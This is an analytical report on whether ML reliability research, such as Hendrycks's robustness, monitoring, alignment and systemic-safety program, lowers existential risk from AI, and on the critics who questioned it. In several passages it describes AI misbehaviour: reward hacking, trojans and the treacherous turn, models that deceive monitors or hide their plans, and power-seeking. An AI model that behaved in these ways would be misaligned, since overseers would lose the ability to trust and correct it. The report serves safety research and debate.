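# The continuity argument in ML safety: whether making today's systems reliable lowers existential risk

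## The ML safety program and the critics it had to answer

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. ML safety is research into how such programs fail and how to make their failures rarer and less harmful. It is also the name of a particular research program that Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, set out with several co-authors in 2021 and 2022. The program's four areas are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Much of the work would look familiar to an engineer from another field, since it deals with problems such as image classifiers that misclassify road signs and forecasting models whose confidence estimates are too high.

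Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that ML safety research makes present systems dependable and also lowers the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe from far more capable systems later on. This report calls that claim "the continuity argument" for convenience, since the literature has no settled name for it and its defenders don't use the phrase. If the argument holds, a large body of publishable and commercially useful research also helps prevent human extinction. Otherwise, people whose chief worry is extinction may be spending their careers on work that doesn't address it.

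### Reliability and existential risk

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing over a stated time or number of uses. Engineers often count it in nines. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, define the number of nines as k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so 90% success is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each added nine divides the failure rate by ten. For most products, further nines eventually stop being worth their price. Few people would pay much extra for a printer that jams once in a million pages instead of once in a hundred thousand.

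Hendrycks and Mazeika define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. They consider no failure rate tolerable for such risks, because humanity cannot recover from even one failure. They assume, while calling the assumption simplistic, that catastrophe strikes at random and at a constant rate. Each added nine of reliability then makes civilisation last ten times as long on average: a 1% annual chance of catastrophe gives an expected 100 years, and a 0.1% chance gives 1,000. This calculation puts printers and extinction on the same scale, but it doesn't show whether adding a nine of reliability on road signs lowers extinction risk at all, which is the point in dispute.

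Different people studied reliability and existential risk, partly because the methods differed. Reliability engineers learn from failures that recur. They test parts until they break, investigate crashes and, where a system is simple enough, prove mathematically that it cannot enter a dangerous state. Advanced AI has not caused a catastrophe that researchers could study in this way. The people who wrote about that risk worked mostly at a few small institutes, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

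Standing also mattered. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early supporter, recalled that Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, was outside both industry and academia. Apart from Peter Thiel, almost nobody influential paid attention to its arguments, and many AI researchers preferred to keep their distance. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) introduced a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Conn described watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing researchers insist, often and firmly, that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

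A few people moved in both circles. In October 2013 Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who both later helped write the texts described below, met Yudkowsky to dispute MIRI's strategy. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, records a disagreement about testing. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for new cases drawn from the same source as the tested ones, and he thought a superintelligent machine able to rewrite itself would operate in conditions that no trial had sampled. Steinhardt answered that a system that repeated whatever had worked before, without analyzing its own robustness, might well be unfriendly but also would not function. He thought a machine had to be fairly robust before it could be powerful. Neither persuaded the other, and both positions recur in every later round of the argument.

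### How the program took shape

Steinhardt, by then a doctoral student in machine learning, set out his own position two years later in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He asked whether AI deserves as much safety engineering as a bridge, and whether it also deserves precautions beyond the usual ones. He answered yes to the first question, even for the short term, because the field had no mature methods for making its models transparent, modular or robust. His example was a classifier that picks out names in text, which scored 92% on one dataset and 58% on another that looked much the same.

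Steinhardt tentatively supported extra precautions for the long term, for reasons that don't apply to building bridges. A machine that learns false facts may detect the error when its predictions fail, he wrote, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. He then listed research that people could begin at once with the distant risk in view, such as algorithms that learn values instead of having programmers write them in, and methods for making a machine's reasoning transparent. In many cases, he thought, this work would also improve existing systems. This is a modest form of the continuity argument, because Steinhardt treated the ordinary and extraordinary problems as separate and claimed only that some of the remedies overlap.

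The text that brought the subject to a wide ML audience came a year later. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for working ML researchers, and they were such researchers themselves: the six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Steinhardt was one of them. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. They illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

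- It knocks over a vase because the direct route is faster (negative side effects).
- It earns its reward for a clean room by switching off its own vision, so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask about every object, and must still learn to throw out a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone (scalable oversight).
- It tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
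- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift, meaning a change between the conditions of training and those of use).

Amodei and colleagues wrote of the scenarios that occupied MIRI and Bostrom that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and added that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah's post announcing the paper, likewise described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative. Neither text dismisses the distant risk. Amodei and colleagues called the danger of larger accidents harder to gauge, but still expected their practical work to be useful against risks "both short- and long-term". They reasoned that the same five problems should grow more serious as systems act more on their own, in more complicated surroundings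 and with fewer chances for a person to step in. These trends are a reason to think the problems will persist, but they don't show that a fix found for the cleaning robot will still work on a much more capable system.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) turned a list of problems into a program for a field. Nicholas Carlini worked at Google. John Schulman of OpenAI and Steinhardt, by then at Berkeley, had both worked on the 2016 paper. The new paper defined ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event that could happen today, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. A long-term risk lies in the future and may involve systems that nobody has built. The definition covers both kinds of risk without saying how one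 bears on the other.

They argued for urgency from the history of engineering, which required no opinion about superintelligence. They cited an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They also pointed to the internet, which has needed security patches ever since its designers gave no thought to security, and to the Boeing 737 MAX, where competitive pressure led to unsafe design choices and two crashes that killed 346 people.

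In 2022 Hendrycks addressed existential risk directly in texts for other readers. He and Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to help safety researchers work out how a given project affects existential risk. It ends with a form, the "X-Risk Sheet", that researchers can fill in for their own papers. He and Thomas Woodside wrote "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers already took existential risk from AI seriously. They recommended working as ML researchers do, on small, measurable subproblems. They also urged researchers to pay attention to institutions and safety culture, and to take care to avoid capabilities externalities, the gains in general ability that safety research can cause as a side effect.

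In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside explain that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covers many of the same areas with that risk as the stated motive. In the same year, Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does safety research and tries to draw more researchers into the field.

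### The four research areas

Robustness researchers try to build models that withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for instance, must recognise a partly covered stop sign and must not brake for one printed on a shirt.

Monitoring research helps operators spot hazards, including misuse, hidden model functions and untrustworthy predictions. Part of this work is calibrating models so that, for example, when a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them.

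Alignment research tries to give models goals that match human values, many of which are hard to write down, so that the models themselves are not the source of danger. A cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it finds no mess is misaligned.

Systemic safety research uses ML to reduce dangers around an AI system, such as cyberattacks or poor judgement in the institutions that run it. An example would be an ML-based malware filter that protects the computers on which a hospital runs its diagnostic models.

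Hendrycks and Mazeika connect the areas with a formula from risk analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. The multiplication signs show only that the factors interact, and the formula isn't meant for calculation. For a driver, seat belts lower vulnerability, quiet roads lower exposure, and slow driving lowers the hazard. Similarly, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, alignment lowers the hazard from the model itself, and systemic safety addresses all three.

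The borders between the areas are not fixed. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues placed honesty, by which they meant a model asserting only what it believes, under monitoring, because an honest model is easier for people to supervise. The research problem had barely changed a year later, but Hendrycks and Woodside placed it under alignment for a more alarming reason, that a model able to deceive strategically could hide its plans until nobody could stop it.

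### Two groups of critics and one reply

The program met doubt from two sides. Researchers in AI ethics, along with many in mainstream ML, suspected that it was existential-risk advocacy under a technical name and feared that it would draw attention away from harms AI already causes. This worry became public in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute had issued open letters about the risk. *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023) names four researchers who objected that summer: Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research, and Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, all with ties to the Montreal institute Mila. They objected to the campaign, not the technical program, though the Center's part in both made the two harder to separate. Existential-risk researchers had the opposite complaint, that reliability work does not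 address the real danger. Taylor (2016) and her co-authors at MIRI had already set out their standard for a solution. It must still work on systems far more capable than today's, and it must not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

The continuity argument could answer both groups of critics because each doubted a different half of the program. ML researchers who regard talk of extinction as fantasy still want classifiers that can handle odd road signs, so Hendrycks and colleagues could offer them problems whose solutions would be useful now. For readers of the forum series who found road signs irrelevant, they could argue that people will need the same robustness, monitoring and honesty to control a much stronger system, and should develop the tools and habits before such a system exists. Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted the much larger ML community,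 with its benchmarks and record of solving technical problems, to take up safety work because they thought the older, more theoretical research was hard to scale up.

Under this reply, an ML researcher can work on the problems and ignore the forecast about future systems without losing anything. But for someone worried about extinction, nearly all the value of the work depends on that forecast. A critic from AI ethics can grant every present benefit and still object that people who believe the forecast are choosing which problems the field works on.

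## What the continuity claim says, premise by premise

Hendrycks and his co-authors could give both groups of critics a reply that can be read in at least five ways. The weakest reading is that society can attend to present and future risks at the same time. The strongest is that reliability research and extinction prevention are the same activity. Evidence that settles one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others, so it matters which ones the program's texts assert and which they only suggest.

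### Five readings, from weak to strong

Compatibility is the claim that society can work on both kinds of risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika assert this explicitly. They write that researchers already take current hazards seriously but that "current risks are not the only ones that require attention", and they point out that intelligence and defence agencies commonly plan for threats that don't exist yet. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues also declared strong support for research on the present-day issues of privacy, fairness and ethics. Few people would deny compatibility in principle, but it leaves open how to divide a limited pool of researchers and money, which was the worry in AI ethics. It also gives someone who fears extinction no reason to study road signs, because society can work on both risks without progress on one reducing the other.

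A bolder reading is that present and future failures are the same in kind. After discussing stop signs, Hendrycks and colleagues call the driving problem "only a preview" of the harder problem of rare events in settings more complex than a road. In his comments on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks wrote more bluntly that models that accidentally go off the rails pose an existential risk if they are powerful enough. On this view, a misread stop sign and a catastrophe differ mainly in how much power the failing system has.

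The claim is weaker in other passages. A trojan is a hidden function that makes a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. Hendrycks and Mazeika call trojans a "microcosm" for studying the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak or watched and turns on its overseers once it can succeed. This requires only that trojans resemble the treacherous turn closely enough for researchers to learn from them.

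The claim of shared remedy is that methods which fix present failures will help with future ones. Proving that the failures are alike would not establish this, because similar problems can need different remedies. A kitchen extinguisher, for example, can't put out a forest fire. Hendrycks and colleagues assert the claim in an appendix, where they list twelve research problems and tick the kinds of risk that progress on each would directly reduce. All twelve get a tick for future risks and at least one for near-term risks. But they use "future risks" to mean mid- to long-term challenges for ML systems and for the organisations and institutions around them, and these need not be existential.

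In another table in the same appendix, which comes closer to addressing extinction, Hendrycks and colleagues grade the importance of each problem with one to three dots. Two dots mean that progress would directly reduce the risk of a potential permanent catastrophe, and every problem gets at least two. They call the grades a rough sketch. Hendrycks gave his reasons in the newsletter, in a few lines for each problem. He wrote, for example, that honest models would avoid many treacherous turns and that better software security would make it harder for powerful models to spread. He wrote only "Obvious" for proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal.

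The diffuse-effect reading does not require any of today's methods to survive. Early safety work might change who enters the field, what they regard as normal practice and how much a safety feature costs to add, and those changes might make later systems safer. This reading assumes less about the technology than the shared-remedy reading does, but more about how early work affects people. Hendrycks and Mazeika assert it at length.

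None of these texts equates reliability research with existential-risk reduction, and one passage contradicts that view. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear weapons are "a reliable and dependable technology", yet became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. The danger came from the institutions that controlled the weapons. In the newsletter, Hendrycks writes that "it's hard to be safe without high reliability". That makes reliability close to necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

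Still, a reader could come away with the identity claim. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sample X-Risk Sheet for a well-known method of making image classifiers resist small malicious changes to their inputs. They write that building robust objectives is "a good way to reduce x-risk" from powerful, misaligned systems. In the same answer, they concede that the method's measure of those changes may not be relevant to objectives at all. A reader who misses that concession could think the image classifier paper directly reduces existential risk.

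### The argument in five premises

Most of the technical dispute concerns shared failure and shared remedy. Put together, and with the assumptions they need, they make an argument with five premises:

1. The failure occurs in present systems.
2. A future catastrophe would be an instance of the same failure.
3. Methods that reduce the failure now will still reduce it in far more capable systems.
4. Nobody else would do the work in time anyway.
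5. The work does not speed up the danger by as much as it reduces it.

If all five premises hold for a piece of research, doing it lowers existential risk. They have to hold for each method separately, since what is true of anomaly detectors may not be true of calibration. Small doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The research could still be worth doing at those odds because extinction is at stake, but a column of twelve ticks suggests much better odds than that.

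The premise holds only for failures that current systems show, which researchers can check by testing models. Current systems clearly misread signs and make overconfident forecasts, but in 2021 it was less clear that any deliberately evaded monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues called it "conceivable" that future agent-like models would adopt covert behaviour, and they took their precedents from outside ML. Simple digital organisms had evolved to play dead when a monitor was watching, and Volkswagen had built cars that evaded emissions tests.

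Nobody can check directly whether a catastrophe would be an instance of a familiar failure, because no such catastrophe has happened. Evidence against the premise would have to come from serious incidents, or careful studies of how a disaster might unfold, that repeatedly pointed to some other cause. In their sample sheet for Neural Cleanse, a technique that reconstructs the trigger of a trojan, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the work could be irrelevant to existential risk if present trojans are very different from the hidden functions of advanced AI. Such a difference would count against the premise, but at the time nobody had the advanced system needed for the comparison.

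The premise that methods carry over is easier to test experimentally. A team can develop a method on a weak model, apply it to a series of stronger ones and measure how the benefit changes. If the benefit vanishes as the models improve, the premise is false for that method.

The program's own account of engineering history gives some reason for doubt here. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ML needs its own safety research because safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not generalise to the new problems of software, and they expect that methods for software will not generalise to ML. A sceptic can ask why methods for present models should then generalise to far more capable ones.

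The best available answer is that the next step may not be a change of technology. In the Neural Cleanse sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika see at least some chance that the work will transfer, partly because deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, appears durable. Hendrycks cautions in *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a section of his 2024 textbook, the AI Safety Book, that small systems that work safely do not guarantee safe large ones, because new behaviour can "switch on" as a system grows. He still thinks that scaling up a safe system is more likely to succeed than building a large and complex one from scratch. That is a reason to start with small, safe systems, but it leaves open how much of their safety will survive as they grow.

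The premise that nobody else would do the work is false wherever customer demand would have led companies to produce the same method at about the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues gave adversarial robustness, the study of deliberate attacks on models, their lowest grade for neglect, which they reserve for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. They add that unforeseen kinds of attack get much less attention. The premise that the work doesn't speed up the danger is false for any method that adds more risk by improving general capabilities than it removes by improving safety.

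### How much of the risk the work covers

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that risk falls, not by how much. A project that cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth and one that cuts it by a millionth would both satisfy them. The program offers two tools relevant to the size of the reduction: its risk equation and its count of nines.

The equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability helps explain why calibration research and cyberdefence might both count as safety work though they share almost no methods. But it describes one hazard at a time. To get the total risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika would weight the hazards by their probabilities and add them up. Reducing vulnerability to one hazard therefore shrinks one term in the sum, and the benefit depends on how large the other terms are.

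Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a version of the equation that divides by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a strong AI system, that ability may be zero, and they conclude that the risk of an existential event is "limitlessly great". This is better read as a reminder that nobody recovers from extinction than as arithmetic. Taken as arithmetic, it would make the equation useless for choosing between projects, since half of a limitless risk is still limitless.

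Measuring reliability in nines makes it possible to calculate the effect of an improvement, since each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 critical decisions a year, and a failure in any one would be catastrophic. At four nines, each decision fails with probability 0.0001, which gives 0.1 expected failures a year. Five nines gives 0.01.

We can now add a separate fault that causes a catastrophe at a rate of 0.01 a year and that work on these decisions doesn't affect. Perhaps the operators gave the system the wrong goal, which it pursues very reliably. The numbers are invented, and the last column again assumes that catastrophe happens at random and at a constant rate.

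| Nines per decision | Failures a year from decisions | Failures a year from the separate fault | Total a year | Average wait for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | about 9 years |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | about 91 years |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | about 99 years |

Going from four nines to five makes the average wait more than five times as long. Going to six nines almost doubles it again, and going to seven adds only eight years. Further work on the decisions can't raise the average wait above 100 years.

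In general, if the work covers a share s of the total risk, one more nine of reliability leaves 1 − 0.9s of the total. When s is 91%, as in the first row, about 18% of the risk remains. When s is 1%, more than 99% remains, and even perfect reliability would remove only 1%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that added nines do not have steeply diminishing returns for existential risk, because each one makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. This is correct for nines that measure civilisation's chance of avoiding catastrophe from any cause. But a researcher who improves a classifier adds nines to a component, and the table shows that returns for components diminish very steeply. To work out how much a component's nines add to civilisation's, a defender of the program needs an estimate of s, and neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 guide gives one.

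The defender can fairly reply that the program is a portfolio. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that safety needs work on all four areas, which they picture as layers of protection that each stop some of what the others miss. An anomaly detector might notice the system with the wrong goal, so the program could address that separate fault too. The program as a whole may therefore cover a large share of the risk. But a given paper on image classifiers can't be credited with the risk that alignment work covers, so its own value remains unsettled.

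The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. This was Yudkowsky's point against Steinhardt in 2013, and it matters most when something is searching for failures. With four nines of reliability, roughly one in ten thousand randomly chosen inputs fails. An attacker who can look for those inputs, or an AI system that gains by finding them, may hit them far more often.

### Diffuse effects and the demand for a direct link

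Hendrycks and Mazeika would object that all this asks too much of individual projects. They write that "it is simplistic to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risks directly". A researcher who must link her work to a particular failure mode has to describe a linear chain of causes, and they think such accounts leave out indirect and remote causes.

The argument draws on systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex plants and organisations, and in particular on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods of accident analysis look for a root cause that set off a chain of events ending in the failure. Systems engineers look for contributing factors instead. Suppose an operator ignores an alarm because the last hundred were false. The ignored alarm comes at the end of the chain, but a badly tuned detector, a manager who never repaired it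 and a budget that left one person on the night shift all contributed. An engineer who improves the detector makes accidents less likely, even though she can't identify a particular accident she prevented.

The contributing factors that Hendrycks and Mazeika list for AI include the cost of safety features, safety teams' resources, the rewards a field gives for safety work, leaders' judgement and competitive pressure. They give special weight to safety culture, meaning the attitudes of a system's creators towards safety. Leveson considers safety culture the most important thing to fix.

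They extend the idea to systems that don't exist yet with an argument about early design. The 75% estimate for early safety decisions comes from a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition. An aircraft has a definite early phase, but applying the figure to AI means treating the present state of a whole research field as the early phase of machines that people will build later. That is reasonable if future systems inherit today's design choices, as the internet inherited its early protocols. If developers switch to a different architecture first, they will make the decisive early choices then, and work on the old design will have influenced those choices much less.

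Hendrycks and colleagues also give a stronger reason for starting early, which is that safety methods need time as well as expert review, because experts can miss flaws. Their example is Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. The proof was peer-reviewed and published, and it went unchallenged for years until somebody found the mistake.

The argument from crises comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". If a frightening accident made governments want rules for AI quickly, they could require anomaly detectors, but only if somebody had already made such detectors simple and reliable. This would help prevent extinction only if the crisis came before the catastrophe and left people time to act. Officials in a hurry may also adopt a poor method because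 it is already available.

Diffuse effects can also do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will create a false sense of security and lead companies to release models sooner. They reply that many companies clearly lack credible safety efforts already, and that the community should be on guard in future. They thereby concede that safety work could have this effect, so a defender who claims a diffuse benefit needs some evidence that the effect is helpful rather than harmful.

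Such evidence is hard to get because nobody can compare civilisations that did robustness research with civilisations that didn't, whereas systems engineers have a long record of accidents and can compare plants that fail often with plants that rarely do. In the AI Safety Book's *Conclusion* to its material on complex systems, Hendrycks calls AI safety a "wicked problem", one that needs continuing effort and changing strategies and that nobody will solve once and for all, as they might a mathematical puzzle. If he is right, no single test will settle whether the program worked.

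Hendrycks and Mazeika's case against direct links only rebuts the demand for a single causal chain from a paper to a prevented disaster. A sceptic can drop that demand and still ask what the research is supposed to change and how anyone would notice the change. Feedback loops and multiple causes have observable effects, which is how engineers learned about them.

The X-Risk Sheet does part of this. It has separate questions for direct and diffuse effects, and its guidance suggests that researchers say what would change their minds. It also includes a warning that no single answer decisively shows whether work is relevant to existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sample sheets for adversarial training (the image-classifier method), Outlier Exposure (a way of training anomaly detectors) and Jiminy Cricket (25 text adventure games that score how morally an agent behaves). Under diffuse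 effects they list a few factors, such as "standards", "audits" and "safety culture", but they don't estimate the size of any effect or describe a sign that it has occurred. One could write a similar list for almost any careful ML paper.

In a different part of the form, they make a firmer claim about the drawbacks of safety features. They report that most real-world image classifiers do not use adversarial training because it lowers accuracy, makes training less efficient and is harder to implement. They hope that further research will reduce these drawbacks. People can count how many companies use a method, so adoption can be tracked. The diffuse claim gains support if the drawbacks shrink and adoption rises, but loses support, at least for this method, if adoption hasn't changed after many years of papers.

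Claims about culture can be tested in similar ways. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety, and he expected researchers who had learned to deal with existing risks to be easier to recruit to work on unfamiliar ones. Someone could track how many people who entered the field through robustness later took up problems specific to catastrophe, and compare them with people who entered because of the catastrophe argument.

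At the end of the 2021 appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues give a version of the diffuse claim that might hold even if every method in the program failed. They write that whichever safety problems turn out to matter most, success rests on "having a large and capable research community". This would favour robustness over other subjects only if robustness were better at drawing capable people into safety, and someone choosing a research topic because they fear extinction would need evidence of that.

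## The charge that continuity is rhetoric for two audiences

A critic who suspects that the continuity argument is salesmanship can quote its own defenders. In the fifth "Pragmatic AI Safety" post, Hendrycks and Woodside admit that many of the 2021 paper's academic readers "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Yet existential risk is the reason they give forum readers for much of the same work. People who give different reasons to different audiences may believe both, or they may believe one and use the other to get people to listen. Comparing the two texts helps to tell which happened here.

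### The same problems with different reasons

Anomaly detectors flag inputs or behaviour unlike anything in a model's training. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues explained their value by pointing to the organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have been fairly good at avoiding catastrophes. Similar organisations may one day run ML systems. Their operators would need early warnings, but would start to ignore them if too many were false alarms. Detectors could also catch malicious users, who tend to try new tactics because operators already recognise the old ones.

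A year later the list of hazards begins with proxy gaming, rogue ML systems and deceptive ones. Hendrycks and Woodside want a "watchdog" that would detect rogue AI agents early enough for people to act, and tripwires for systems that nobody yet considers safe. They also hope to detect "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Yet they describe the same current research as the 2021 paper. It includes out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs from outside the training data, and one-class learning, which trains a detector on examples of one kind so that it flags everything else.

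The reasons for honesty research changed in a similar way. In 2021 the stated problem was that language models gave fluent but invented explanations, and different ones when asked again. In 2022 it was the danger of hidden plans, which operators could ask an honest model to reveal. But both texts argue, in an identical sentence, that models which assert only what they believe would give human monitors a more accurate impression of their beliefs. Hendrycks and Woodside kept this argument as a secondary motivation for readers who did not need an academic justification, which suggests that the academic reason was sincere.

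The 2021 paper also contains hints of the other reason. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who can't tell when to override a model may "cede too much control". They suggest that advanced agents might deceive people without malice, because deception wins approval, and that capable planners could hide this from their monitors. They mention self-preservation and power-seeking as goals a system might pick up unintentionally. In the appendix, they grade problems by their bearing on permanent catastrophes.

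But the word "existential" appears only in the reference list, in the title of a report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on "human existential safety". In the body of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe that report as a commentary on safety research directions. A careful reader could work out that they feared losing control of AI, but this would be easy to miss in a quick read.

The two lists of problems aren't identical either:

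| Problem | 2021 paper | 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events, such as odd stop signs | The first problem discussed | No section of its own |
| Deliberate attacks on models | Two dots for importance | Three dots |
| Power-seeking | Half a sentence | The first area discussed, three dots |
| Transparency of a model's inner workings | Part of the search for hidden functions | A separate area, three dots |
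| Cooperation among AI systems | A possible future area | A separate area, three dots |

The two texts may use slightly different scales for their dots. Still, writing for people who feared extinction led Hendrycks to drop the road signs as a separate topic and put power-seeking first. This is evidence against the suspicion that he only added a more frightening introduction to an unchanged agenda. But it also shows that somewhat different research suits each of the two aims, a difference the continuity argument tends to obscure.

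### Recruitment, borrowed authority and the choice of harms

Critics can grant all this and still object to the name "ML safety". A student might join the field, or an official might fund it, to build better classifiers, without realising that its founders see it as a way to prevent extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles catastrophic risks, quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article about the spread of concern about extinction from AI at Stanford and other elite universities. Critics in the article said that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Someone who holds that view has reason to dislike a technical program that brings newcomers to the cause.

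Hendrycks and Woodside's post gives this worry some support. They list community building among the motives for studying adversarial robustness. They note that few people associate trojan research with safety and see a chance to steer that field towards existential risk and to give safety researchers "career capital". They also call faithful outputs "a very easy sell to the ML community". These remarks show that they thought about recruitment when they chose and described research areas.

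A researcher's motives don't affect whether a result is true, though. A detector that finds 90% of planted trojans does so whether its designer fears extinction or wants a job at a security company. A project can also have two good justifications. A council might widen a road both to shorten commutes and to get ambulances to the hospital faster. A councillor who cares only about the ambulances doesn't deceive commuters by telling them their journeys will be shorter, as long as that is true.

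The existential-risk aim wasn't secret, either. By 2022 Hendrycks, the 2021 paper's lead author, had published it under his own name in the guide to x-risk analysis and in public forum posts. But a doctoral student he hoped to recruit would have learned little about why he considered the work urgent if she had read only the 2021 paper. She could fairly complain about a lack of candour, but that wouldn't show that the research was useless for either purpose.

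A critic can also object that the program uses the authority of safety engineering to support a claim about an accident that nobody has seen. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the *Challenger* disaster, and remark that communities ask for "bridges" rather than "safe bridges" because everyone takes their safety for granted. Safety engineers earned that trust by studying actual accidents and testing their remedies.

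Some of this criticism comes from people who work in the engineering discipline that ML safety borrows from. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from a system-safety perspective. Dobbe trained as a control engineer and now teaches at Delft University of Technology, where he studies the engineering, social and political sides of algorithmic systems and aims to give domain experts and affected communities more power. On this view, a field that takes the word "safety" from engineering should take more than the technical half of the discipline.

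The charge only partly fits the program. Hendrycks and his co-authors drew on Leveson's work, including much of what it says about social factors. But they had no accident record for advanced AI to draw on, and comparisons with Chernobyl don't supply one.

The most serious objection concerns which harms count as safety problems. The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues dealt only with accidents, in which a system does harm that its designer didn't intend. Raji and Dobbe took up this definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They matched each of three problems from the 2016 paper with a real use of AI and looked for aspects of the problem that existing frameworks neglect.

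Such a definition can leave out serious harms. Suppose a police force buys face-recognition software to identify people at protests. If the software does exactly what the police want, the protesters may suffer serious harm even though there has been no accident, and making the software more reliable would make things worse for them. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves list a version of this problem among the criticisms of anomaly detection, which is that it could make totalitarianism more feasible.

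The 2021 paper takes a wider view of harm than the 2016 definition. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss companies that invade privacy, cut corners on safety or lie to their customers, and they conclude that the economy's default objective is not fully aligned with human values. But they leave out research on fairness, privacy and ethics "for purposes of scope". Limiting a paper's scope is normal and doesn't deny that other harms exist. It becomes a problem if work labelled "safety" gains money and attention at the expense of work without that label, and whether this happens is an empirical question.

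### Experiments on distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* published a piece titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics share their view that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms, and some add that this benefits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

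They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, with nobody taking part twice. Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five news headlines with short opening texts on one topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not explain the results.

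Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years and their impact if they occurred. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed after people read the headlines. The figure in brackets is the p-value after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

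| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

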